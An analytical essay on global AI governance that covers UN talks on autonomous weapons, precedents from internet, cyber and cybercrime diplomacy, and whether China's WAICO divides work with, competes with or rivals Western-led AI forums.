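Detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017 and began drafting elements of a possible agreement in 2024.

Some of the group's arguments were about single words, such as "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it appears in the group's mandate. Most other states, including most American allies, wanted to remove it, fearing a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone.

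The experts also discussed "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most governments liked this phrase because it lets the amount of control vary. A system defending a ship at sea against missiles may need less supervision than one searching a city for gunmen. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires context-appropriate human control, while the United States considered it useful guidance but not a legal duty.

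Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March, after a group of African states joined. The experts' chair told a later United Nations meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The parties then had to decide at a November conference whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

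*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of that conference. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the proposal over the week, and by Friday night its supporters had stopped insisting that the result be binding.

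At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the new deadline as 2028. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Her description is generous, since any one of the 128 parties can still prevent the instrument from becoming law.

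CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold does not mention China among the governments that weakened it, but this doesn't show that China wanted a strong treaty, because a government with doubts can stay quiet while another blocks it.

### Where the dividing line runs

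The division between China and the West fits military AI reasonably well in 2023 and 2024, when the United States and its allies built the Political Declaration without China and then endorsed the Seoul text that China refused. The division fits much less well after that. China's position changed little, while the United States abandoned its own declaration and turned against UN resolutions it had supported. By 2026 both countries were refusing to sign the text in Spain, and neither was offering an alternative.

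The division over military AI is now only partly one between great powers and other states. The UN votes and the dispute over the word "lethal" fit that pattern to some extent. But Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, endorsed all three REAIM texts, and in 2025 France joined 41 other states in declaring itself ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The three biggest military powers also voted differently on the autonomous weapons resolution, with the United States and Russia voting against it and China abstaining.

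"Everyone else" is not very united on REAIM. At least 27 of the 45 countries on the Spanish list belong to the OECD, and only four (Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal) are among the 37 known signatories of the WAICO agreement. REAIM without the United States therefore looks more like a group of American allies than a coalition of the world's smaller powers.

The coalition for rules on autonomous weapons is much broader and includes members of both Chinese-led and Western-led forums. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on binding rules. Kazakhstan, Lesotho, Mozambique and Pakistan, which have also signed the WAICO agreement, were among the 42 states ready to negotiate in 2025. Russia, which did the most to stop negotiations in Geneva, is also a WAICO founder. Joining a Chinese-led forum on civilian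 AI evidently does not commit a country to China's or Russia's position on weapons.

On autonomous weapons, the clearest division is between a few military powers that want to keep their options open and a large majority of countries that want rules. The majority could avoid the consensus requirement by moving the talks to the General Assembly or negotiating independently, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would probably produce a stronger text. But China, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty, and if they stayed out again, a ban on autonomous weapons would have the least effect on the countries best able to build them.

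## What internet and cyber diplomacy suggest

Governments have already split over digital technology in three disputes: who runs the internet, how states should behave in cyberspace, and how countries should fight cybercrime. Each time, the United States and its allies opposed China, Russia or both, and many of the same arguments are now made about AI. Each dispute ended differently, so each supports a different prediction about AI forums.

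### Who runs the internet

The internet's basic coordination developed outside any treaty. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has managed the domain name system since 1998, and engineers and companies agree on technical standards in other private bodies. Many governments wanted a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. They had a good argument, because the US government supervised ICANN's most important functions under a contract.

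The dispute reached a critical point in Dubai in December 2012, when 151 states met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Some governments tried to extend the treaty to internet communications but failed, as Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)* recounts. The final text said that it did not deal with content, but its opponents still feared that some of its articles could apply to the internet.

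Two other disputes made matters worse, one over a non-binding resolution on governments' role in running the internet and the other over a clause recognizing states' right of access to telecommunications services. The clause passed only after a vote, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012). One delegation objected that human rights "are for individuals, not for States". The clause resembles China's later claim that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

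IP-Watch (2012) reported that 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty in Dubai did so. The American delegation said it could not support a treaty "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance" (quoted in LIRNEasia, 2012). China, Russia, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore signed, while India, Kenya and Costa Rica refused. Kenya has since joined WAICO, but South Korea and Singapore have not, so a country's choice in Dubai is a poor guide to its choice on AI.

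Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012) pointed out that the world now had two sets of telecommunications rules, the 1988 treaty and the new one. This mattered less than it sounds because telecoms companies mostly exchange traffic under private contracts. The 62% majority in Dubai could not take over the domain name system, because ICANN did not depend on the treaty. In 2016 the United States gave up its supervisory contract with ICANN, which removed one of the critics' best arguments.

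Governments still disagree about the treaty. Before the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha, some proposed reopening negotiations and others wanted to stop reviewing the treaty altogether. A group of African countries submitted its own proposal on the review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The ITU's closing announcement did not include the outcome, and only authorized users can read the provisional text (CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*).

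### Wuzhen and the 2025 review

China started its own forum, the World Internet Conference, in Wuzhen in November 2014. At the first meeting, organizers pushed a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors late at night, asking them to endorse respect for every country's "internet sovereignty". The organizers dropped the declaration after complaints. Xi Jinping promoted internet sovereignty in person at Wuzhen a year later.

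In 2022 China turned the conference into a permanent organization based in Beijing. Its members are companies, institutions and individuals, whereas WAICO's are governments.

The Wuzhen conference never replaced ICANN or the UN's own forums, but state control of online information still spread. Basu notes that Iran and Russia, but also India and Indonesia, now use tactics such as internet shutdowns and content blocking. He attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China. The practices a Chinese-led forum defends can therefore become more common even if the forum persuades few countries.

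The World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005, set up an annual discussion meeting called the Internet Governance Forum. When the UN reviewed the internet process that began with the summit, in December 2025, some members of the G77 and China wanted a separate forum for governments only. The UN instead made the existing forum permanent and gave governments their own track within it, where they can work out positions before discussing them with everyone else.

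The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2025), a research group that favours governance by non-state groups, thinks this could work. But it sees a risk that moving the forum inside the UN bureaucracy will make internet governance more state-led. It had wanted the UN to end the summit process and let the forum become independent.

The review nearly failed. A compromise draft met objections a few days before the deadline, and the president of the General Assembly had to step in, according to Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December. The United States did not ask for a vote but dissociated itself from parts of the text, including references to the UN's scientific panel on AI. It opposed international governance of the internet and strongly supported the multistakeholder model. India also supported a multistakeholder approach but wanted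 states to have the primary role in global decisions.

The new arrangement has some funding, unlike the UN's AI panel and dialogue. UN officials estimated that it would cost about $1.4 million, including six posts in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which houses the forum's staff. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) records their warning that the funding depended on the UN having enough cash. Three weeks later, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from that department.

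IGP draws two lessons from the summit process that should worry supporters of new AI forums. First, governments agreed in 2005 on "enhanced cooperation" among themselves without settling what it meant, and a working group that met from 2016 to 2018 produced nothing substantive. Second, governments can sign up to a promise to close a digital divide for twenty years without doing much to close it. The Digital Solidarity Fund, meant to help connect poorer countries, was in IGP's view an "abject failure" in Africa, and most of the progress came from private investment.

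### How states behave in cyberspace

The second dispute was about what governments may do to one another's computers. From 2004 the UN discussed this in small groups of government experts. In 2015 one of these groups agreed on eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group's talks broke down in 2017, largely over how international law on self-defence and armed conflict applied to cyberattacks.

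In December 2018 the UN General Assembly passed two rival resolutions. The Russian resolution created a working group open to every UN member and passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The American one created another small expert group, with 25 members, and passed by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. China supported the Russian resolution and voted against the American one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 countries must have voted for both (119 + 138 − 193) rather than choosing between Moscow and Washington.

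The two groups worked in parallel for about two years. China, Russia and the United States took part in both, and in 2021 each group adopted a report by consensus that built on the 2015 norms. The reports were similar enough that keeping two groups made little sense. France, Egypt and others had already proposed a single permanent process. Later in 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution backing one open working group, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

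Russia got the format it wanted, since the surviving group was open to all states. The norms remained, though, and Russia did not get the binding treaty it sought, so the Western side mostly prevailed on substance. The group continued to meet after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in July 2025 it agreed to set up a permanent successor, also within the UN.

Deciding by consensus made the merged process easier for everyone to accept, because any government could block a rule it disliked. It also limited what the process could do, and governments continued to hack one another throughout.

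### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments ended up with two cybercrime treaties. The first, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, dates from 2001 and entered into force in 2004. It helps police in different countries use similar laws and share electronic evidence. An encyclopedia entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, reports that 81 countries had ratified the Budapest Convention as of 2025, including several outside Europe.

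Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, arguing that its rules on access to data abroad violated sovereignty. China and India also stayed out. Countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation approved by all existing parties, and most of them had no part in writing the text. The same grievances, exclusion and having to accept other people's rules, later helped China recruit members for WAICO.

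In 2019 Russia won a General Assembly vote to begin work on a UN cybercrime treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. The United States and its European allies voted against it but then took part in the negotiations. The resulting treaty was much narrower than Russia's original idea. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes that Moscow wanted to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities" but got a treaty on crimes such as hacking and fraud. Russia plans to ratify it with reservations.

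The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. Ten months later, 71 states and the EU signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi, according to the United Nations. By October 2026, the page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 94 signatory states and the EU. The signatories include China, Russia, India, Britain, France and Germany, but not the United States. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

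In January 2026, after the UN Cybercrime Convention had been signed, governments still failed to agree on how civil society should take part in its future meetings. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes concerns about proposals that would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Under such a rule, a campaign group could attend a meeting but not explain how its own government had misused the treaty.

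Another UN meeting, in January 2027, will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as a new opening for Russia to pursue control of information. Governments that lose an argument over a treaty's text can raise it again when a protocol is negotiated.

### What went with each outcome

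| Dispute | Votes or signatures | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the internet | 89 of 144 delegations signed in Dubai | Rival tracks persist | A working system that did not depend on the treaty |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 119–46 for the Russian group; 138–12 for the American one | Merger in the UN | Same major powers in both groups; shared norms; nothing binding |
| Cybercrime | About 81 ratifications for Budapest; 95 signatories and 3 ratifications for the UN treaty | Two treaties side by side | A useful older treaty that many states could not shape; a newer one similar enough to join as well |

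Three cases are too few to prove that these conditions caused the outcomes. Dubai also fits two rows, because it split states into two camps and left two telecommunications treaties in force. Still, states had little reason to want both of those treaties, because the newer one revised the older. With cybercrime, by contrast, a country such as Britain can use the Budapest Convention with its existing partners and the UN treaty with other countries.

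Twenty-five of the OECD's 38 members have signed a cybercrime convention even though Russia proposed it, but none has signed the WAICO agreement. The most likely reason is that Western governments spent more than two years negotiating the convention and removed much of what they disliked, whereas China offered them WAICO with the main design already settled.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

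In Dubai, the United States and its allies could protect the internet's existing arrangements just by refusing to sign. AI governance has no such arrangements to protect. Computers around the world need a common set of addresses to find one another, but AI models can work without sharing anything, and companies can release and run them without the OECD.

WAICO's task is easier than Wuzhen's because it does not have to displace a system that already works. But without such a system, the two sides also have one less reason to stay together. China objected to American influence over ICANN, but leaving the common domain name system would have cut Chinese companies off from foreign customers, and splitting AI forums has no comparable consequence.

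The supply of advanced chips is AI's nearest equivalent to a system that everyone depends on, but the comparison is not very close. The US government controls access to chips through export licences, whereas other countries' companies, engineers and campaigners have a say in ICANN, which gave them their own reasons to defend it.

AI is also more concentrated than the internet, which consists of thousands of separate networks whose operators had to cooperate. Computing power for AI is concentrated in the United States and China, and a few companies build the most capable models. An agreement between those two countries could matter more than 89 signatures, and one among all other countries might barely affect those companies.

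That applies to building advanced AI more than to using it. Police forces, banks and hospitals everywhere use AI, and open-weight models let many more organizations adapt it. Rules on use could spread widely without US or Chinese consent. But governments need to coordinate less on these rules than on cybercrime, where a detective in Lagos may be unable to finish a case without records from a company in Dublin.

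American policy has also changed, but only partly. The United States opposed a UN role in running the internet in 2012 and still opposed one in 2025. On AI, it has gone from sponsoring a UN resolution to rejecting global governance. In Dubai in 2012, 54 other delegations also declined to sign the treaty, but only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's AI panel. The United States was also defending an existing system of internet governance in 2012. It has since lost interest in much of the Western-led work on AI, leaving the EU, Japan and other allies to continue it.

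### Which predictions still hold

The prediction that rival tracks will persist holds up best, but for a different reason. Internet forums stayed divided because the defenders already had a working system, while AI forums can stay divided because neither side needs the other's forum to develop or sell AI. WAICO could grow well beyond 38 members without weakening the OECD, much as the Dubai majority left ICANN unaffected.

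A merger in the UN is plausible only for discussion and scientific evidence. The two cyber groups were temporary committees, so governments could merge them by letting one mandate lapse. WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters, and its members, including China, have no obvious reason to give them up. The UN's AI panel and dialogue are better candidates for a common process because they already include both sides and cannot make binding rules.

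Even that would need the United States to tolerate it. The cyber groups merged when the United States and Russia sponsored the same resolution. The United States and China came close on AI in 2024, when they co-sponsored each other's resolutions, but the cooperation did not last. The 2025 internet review suggests a less ambitious possibility, in which the United States lets a text pass but lists the parts it rejects.

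Two competing AI treaties are the least likely outcome for now. The Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement serve such different purposes that a country can sign both, as Georgia did. The situation would parallel cybercrime only if WAICO's members wrote their own rules on matters such as testing models or sharing data. If China let other governments negotiate the text from the beginning, as they did on cybercrime, some OECD countries might sign it. If China presented a finished draft, they would probably refuse to sign, as 55 delegations did in Dubai.

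## Competition, division of labour or two separate systems

The disputes over the internet, cyberattacks and cybercrime left governments with what political scientists call a *regime complex*. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, used the term for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them.

Their example was the ownership of seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a sample of a wild plant and use it. During the twentieth century, governments began to treat the genes of wild plants as national property and let companies patent products made from those genes. Five separate international arrangements contributed to this change, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the UN's biodiversity convention. Neither of those two agreements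 ranked above the other, and a company could hold a valid patent on a cancer drug made from a rainforest flower while the country where the flower grew demanded a share of the profits under the biodiversity convention.

Raustiala and Victor expected four things to happen in a regime complex, and all four are visible in AI governance:

- Existing texts influence new ones. China's 2024 UN resolution borrowed the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American one.
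- Governments look for the forum that suits them best, a habit known as *forum shopping*. China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in UN talks, where it can block a decision.
- Rules from different forums do not quite match, because different people negotiate them on different timetables.
- Negotiators avoid open contradictions by using broad wording and leaving the details for later. The WAICO agreement's "align and coordinate" is a good example.

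Researchers were already describing AI governance as a regime complex before China proposed WAICO. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the field fitted that description, and Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several institutions rather than one. The term therefore gives little indication of whether WAICO will cooperate with the older forums, compete with them or ignore them.

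### Is China contesting an existing institution?

A second concept, *contested multilateralism*, covers the more hostile cases. Morse and Keohane's *Contested multilateralism* (2014) uses the term for cases where governments or others unhappy with one multilateral institution use another to challenge its rules, practices or mission. The challengers can move an issue to an existing forum (*regime shifting*) or found a new one (*competitive regime creation*).

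In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger international protection for patents, but developing countries resisted at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country had one vote. The rich countries shifted regimes by moving the subject into world trade talks, where they could link it to lower tariffs. Developing countries later created a competing regime on genetically modified organisms. They led negotiations on a separate treaty in 2000 because they wanted more freedom to regulate these organisms than they expected under trade rules.

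Morse and Keohane set three conditions. An institution with a mission, rules and settled practices must already exist in the field. A dissatisfied coalition must turn its attention to a different institution. That institution's rules and practices must conflict with the existing ones or change them significantly. Coalitions usually take this route after failing to reform the older institution from inside, and they need a realistic alternative.

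It is debatable whether AI governance had an existing institution for China to contest. The UN's advisory body found no comprehensive global framework for AI in 2024, which suggests that China was filling a gap. But the OECD had AI principles, a committee to monitor them and 47 adherents. China is not an OECD member, but Morse and Keohane allow for challenges from outsiders, so the OECD probably counts as an institution China could contest.

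This is harder to apply because China's main complaint seems to be about American export controls, which are one government's policy. If China created WAICO mainly in response to them, it was not contesting a multilateral institution.

China meets the second condition more clearly. It was dissatisfied, and it had the money, headquarters and technology to build an alternative. It also had little chance of meeting the OECD's entry requirements and changing the organisation from inside, though it is not known to have tried. WAICO's other founders are less obviously dissatisfied. Brazil still adheres to the OECD principles, and an Indonesian minister sees no necessary conflict between WAICO and Pax Silica.

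WAICO does not yet meet the third condition, because its agreement contains hardly any rules on AI. A government can follow every OECD principle and still be a WAICO member in good standing. WAICO admits countries without a test of values, but this does not change what the OECD or GPAI requires.

Guey and colleagues compare WAICO to competitive regime creation, which was reasonable in June 2026, when it was still a proposal. The agreement that governments signed a month later gives China a base it could use to contest Western-led rules, but China has not yet done so. China's work at the UN is not a clear case of regime shifting either, because the resolution on capacity-building that it took to the General Assembly in 2024 reaffirmed the American one.

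The United States fits part of the description better than China does. It opposed the UN's scientific panel from inside the UN, lost the vote and later won other countries' support for a statement on pro-innovation regulation. But the statement does not challenge the panel's work, and Washington had launched Pax Silica before the vote.

### A map of more than a hundred institutions

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions to make the first systematic map of the field, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the results, the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly specialized by function.

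Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, which appears to be an earlier version of the project, explains the approach. It uses a new dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and describes the field along four dimensions: scale (the number of institutions), diversity (how much they differ), density (how much they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some have authority over others).

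The weak specialization is the most useful finding here because, if many institutions were already doing similar work, WAICO had little division of labour to join. It could still avoid duplication by choosing a task the others had neglected.

The map's coverage ends too early to show whether WAICO has done this. The map records how institutions relate to one another but not what they value, so it would not distinguish a forum devoted to human rights from one devoted to sovereignty. Any count of institutions also ignores their importance, so adding WAICO to a list of more than a hundred would lengthen it by less than 1%, however important WAICO is.

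### Three possibilities and their signs

WAICO and the Western-led forums could develop in three ways. They could divide the work within one loose regime complex, for instance with the OECD collecting reports from companies and WAICO training officials. They could compete within the same complex for members, influence and control of the wording of UN texts. Or they could become the centres of two rival complexes, each with its own members, rules and technology. The table shows what to expect in each case.

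| Sign | Division of labour | Competition in one complex | Two rival complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Many countries belong to both sides' forums | Some belong to both, and each side recruits others | Almost none belong to both |
| Cross-references | Forums use one another's work | Both sides refer to the UN but rarely to each other | Each side refers only to its own texts |
| Obligations | Compatible | Compatible on paper, with some friction | A country cannot comply with both |
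| Exclusive conditions | None | Informal pressure or rewards | Joining one side rules out the other |
| Technical standards | Shared | Rival proposals in the same standards bodies | Separate standards and incompatible products |

WAICO has no OECD members, which suggests two rival groups, but a few countries, such as Brazil and Kenya, belong to forums on both sides. This overlap rules out a complete split but is too small to suggest a settled division of labour.

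WAICO overlaps much more with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group founded by China, Russia and four Central Asian states. Of the SCO's ten members in 2025, only India is not known to have signed the WAICO agreement. The two organizations could easily reinforce each other, although India has kept its distance from WAICO.

The WAICO agreement and Western-led texts both refer to the UN, but Western-led forums have closer links with one another. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls a text that others build on an "anchor" and a connection to such a text a "hook". For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework can connect to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, so a company might use much of the same information for both.

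Similar links may be forming on the Chinese side. An SCO text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* supports coordinating "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". The WAICO agreement gives WAICO almost the same three tasks. There is no known link of this kind between WAICO and the OECD or the Hiroshima Process. The two sides mainly have the UN in common, which fits competition within one complex better than a division of labour or two separate systems.

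Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and no known provision of either would force it to break the other. The convention also has a *savings clause*, which lets countries that already have an agreement on the same subject keep applying it among themselves, as long as this is consistent with the convention's aims.

Kazakhstan could have more trouble. If it bought a data centre from a Chinese supplier through WAICO, its partners in Pax Silica might complain that it had promised to reduce "excessive dependencies". The Pax Silica declaration is voluntary, so Kazakhstan would not have broken any binding rule, but it might receive less American technology afterwards.

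The sharpest conflicts come from national law. American export controls can forbid a company to supply technology that China believes every country has an equal right to develop. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of a regime complex fits commercial AI reasonably well but not the most advanced strategic systems, where American controls face a Chinese campaign for self-sufficiency. This is a reason not to judge the whole rivalry by its forums. The boundary between commercial and strategic AI is unclear, though, because many of the same chips can train a strategic system and run an ordinary chatbot.

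No forum is known to prohibit its members from joining one on the other side. Informal pressure against joining both is more likely, especially in Southeast Asia. The American promise of technology for "trusted partners" could also exclude WAICO members if Washington decided they were not trustworthy. Kazakhstan's treatment over the next few years will be a good test.

*Technical standards.* The Chinese and US national standards bodies both still work on AI standards in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. China's 2025 Action Plan also names ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as places to develop standards, which suggests that China does not want a completely separate system.

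WAICO has not published any standards. China Policy reports that the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese research body, says WAICO will coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and set transparency standards for algorithms. Magliveras's analysis of the agreement mentions standards only in general terms, so the institute may be describing what it hopes WAICO will do. If WAICO did classify models, the same model might be rated low risk by WAICO and high risk by the EU.

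Standards can also spread without a committee. Veronika Blablová, writing for CEIAS, expects Chinese norms and standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. For example, a health ministry that builds its patient records around a Chinese model, trains its staff on Chinese software and buys Chinese servers may later find an American system too expensive to install, even if no standard forbids it.

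This could eventually produce two separate technical systems, but it has not done so yet. Some Indian start-ups already switch from American models to cheaper Chinese ones, which would be much harder if the two were incompatible. Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle to switching than models are, because a government would have to build a new data centre.

Most signs therefore fit competition inside one complex. The best evidence for a division of labour is the subject China chose for WAICO. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen cases from 0 to 2 on how much each emphasized closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the eight Western-led or European cases scored 0, and none scored 2. Of the other seven, six scored 2 and the ASEAN guide scored 1.

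WAICO thus took up work that Western-led forums had mostly neglected. But those scores do not cover the New Delhi summit, and the United States now offers developing countries loans and volunteers to help them adopt American AI. China and the United States are competing for many of the same customers. WAICO's work also overlaps with the UN's. In the June study, UNESCO scored 2 for its interest in AI access, as did the dialogue and panel, which the researchers treated as one case. These were the highest scores among the UN bodies.

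### A second centre, a display or a supplement to the UN

Guey and colleagues argue that AI governance is acquiring a "second center of gravity", though their detailed account describes less rivalry than that phrase suggests. They consider three roles for WAICO (a competitor to Western clubs, a complement to the UN and a coordinator for the Global South) and think the third fits best. They call WAICO "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address", meaning a group that agrees on positions and then takes them to larger forums. Such a caucus needs those forums to remain important.

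Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 is more worried about the same possibility. He sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. In the CEIAS discussion, he says that China does not need WAICO to replace existing forums, and that it could use WAICO to make state control of information seem normal, an idea members could then promote elsewhere. He notes that China submitted a paper defending cyber sovereignty to the UN's new cybersecurity body the same week it launched WAICO.

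Caster's argument depends on WAICO's members acting together, and it is not yet clear that they will. On autonomous weapons, for example, Brazil proposed negotiations on binding rules while Russia worked to weaken them. His case would be much stronger if members began submitting the same wording on sovereignty at the UN after discussing it in Shanghai.

The Zhongjiao institute describes the split more starkly, as a choice between an open Chinese path through WAICO and an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. But it also lists six areas where the two sides could cooperate, including the risk that models could help people make bioweapons, cross-border digital crime, and common technical standards for civilian AI. Common standards would be especially difficult to achieve if the two systems were truly separate.

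Other work questions whether the sides are China and "the West". CERRE (2026), a think tank that studies regulation in Europe, argues that US federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model by extending state influence over the whole AI industry, from chips to applications. It contrasts the US and China with a loose group of "middle powers", including Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, which prefer international harmonization and non-binding rules. A future division could therefore separate the US from its allies as well as from China.

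Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) also rejects the picture of a great-power race, citing practical cooperation in regional forums that represent 62% of the world economy. The cooperation is real, but the 62% figure comes from research by Turobov and colleagues that includes APEC and the G20, and China and the United States belong to both. Cooperation there is evidence that the rivals still share some forums, but it does not show that most of the world economy lies outside their rivalry.

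Sceptics think WAICO is mainly for show. Blablová sees it mostly as a framework for existing projects and says it is vague, like China's other recent initiatives. The sceptical view fits what is known about WAICO's programme, but is harder to square with the treaty, because members will have to pay contributions and China has ratified it. Blablová thinks WAICO could still be useful to China even if it does little itself, by giving China a regular group of supporters at the UN and more openings for Chinese technology.

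Chinese officials describe something closer to a division of labour, in which the UN remains the main channel for AI governance and WAICO supplements it. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, 2026). The UN could assess the science and hold the general debate while WAICO trained people and arranged projects.

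A division of labour between WAICO and the UN would be sensible, but no known part of the agreement guarantees it. WAICO is independent of the UN, and its job of coordinating governance rules overlaps with the UN's dialogue. The claim that the two divide the work would be more convincing if WAICO planned its training around needs identified by a UN body, or reported its results to one.

### Does fragmentation do harm?

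Much of the concern about WAICO comes from the belief that AI governance is already too fragmented. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that uncoordinated national policies could lead to incompatible rules, which would raise companies' costs and weaken governance. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool in three countries with different bias tests may have to pay for all three.

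But that problem comes from having many laws, not many forums. Another summit raises the company's costs only if governments turn its declaration into a new requirement. A forum could even reduce those costs if it led the three countries to accept the same test.

Having too many forums does create problems, mainly for small governments. Kenya has to follow the network of AI safety institutes, the UN dialogue, the AI summits and, once it ratifies, WAICO's Council. The United States can assign a team to each, but a small ministry may have to send the same official to all of them or miss meetings where others make decisions.

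Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared centralized and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single organization could be more efficient and carry more political weight, but it could also be slow to adapt to new technology and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They thought a well-designed central body might help, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to watch whether the scattered institutions organized themselves or proved inadequate.

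Later work mostly favours improving the scattered system. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) would increase current institutions' capacity and improve coordination between them, because they doubt rival governments could agree on anything more ambitious. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls consolidation premature and argues that no single body could manage such a complex, fast-changing technology. These arguments apply to WAICO too. If a variety of institutions is useful, it is hard to object to WAICO simply for adding another.

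Recent events support the case for having several forums. When the United States stopped its meetings on responsible military AI in 2025, the REAIM summits and the UN talks continued. The Hiroshima reporting scheme continued at the OECD even as G7 leaders paid less attention to it. With only one forum for each subject, a policy change in one capital could have ended work on that subject.

Open conflict between institutions can also improve them. Morse and Keohane describe the *Kadi* case, in which the European Court of Justice in 2008 struck down an EU regulation that carried out UN sanctions against suspected terrorists, because the people on the list had no fair way to challenge their listing. The Security Council then appointed an independent official to review requests for removal, and strengthened her powers in 2011. Twenty-six people had come off the list through this process by 2013,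 and three had been refused.

The patent dispute ended less well. The final trade agreement was almost identical to a draft from the trade talks' secretariat, and developing countries had to accept it or lose the benefits of lower tariffs. In both cases one side could seriously harm the other's interests. The European court used that power to protect individuals, while rich countries used it to obtain rules that weaker countries had resisted. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that whether overlap is good or bad depends on why governments and others turn it into a conflict.

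No AI forum has comparable power over the others, so WAICO and the OECD are unlikely to force each other to change. The effects of fragmentation will depend more on the subject. If China and Italy both train officials in Nairobi, the worst result is probably some wasted money, and Kenya gains a choice of teachers. A choice of rules for dangerous models can be harmful. If one group of countries required developers to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and another allowed them to publish its weights, people everywhere could download it.
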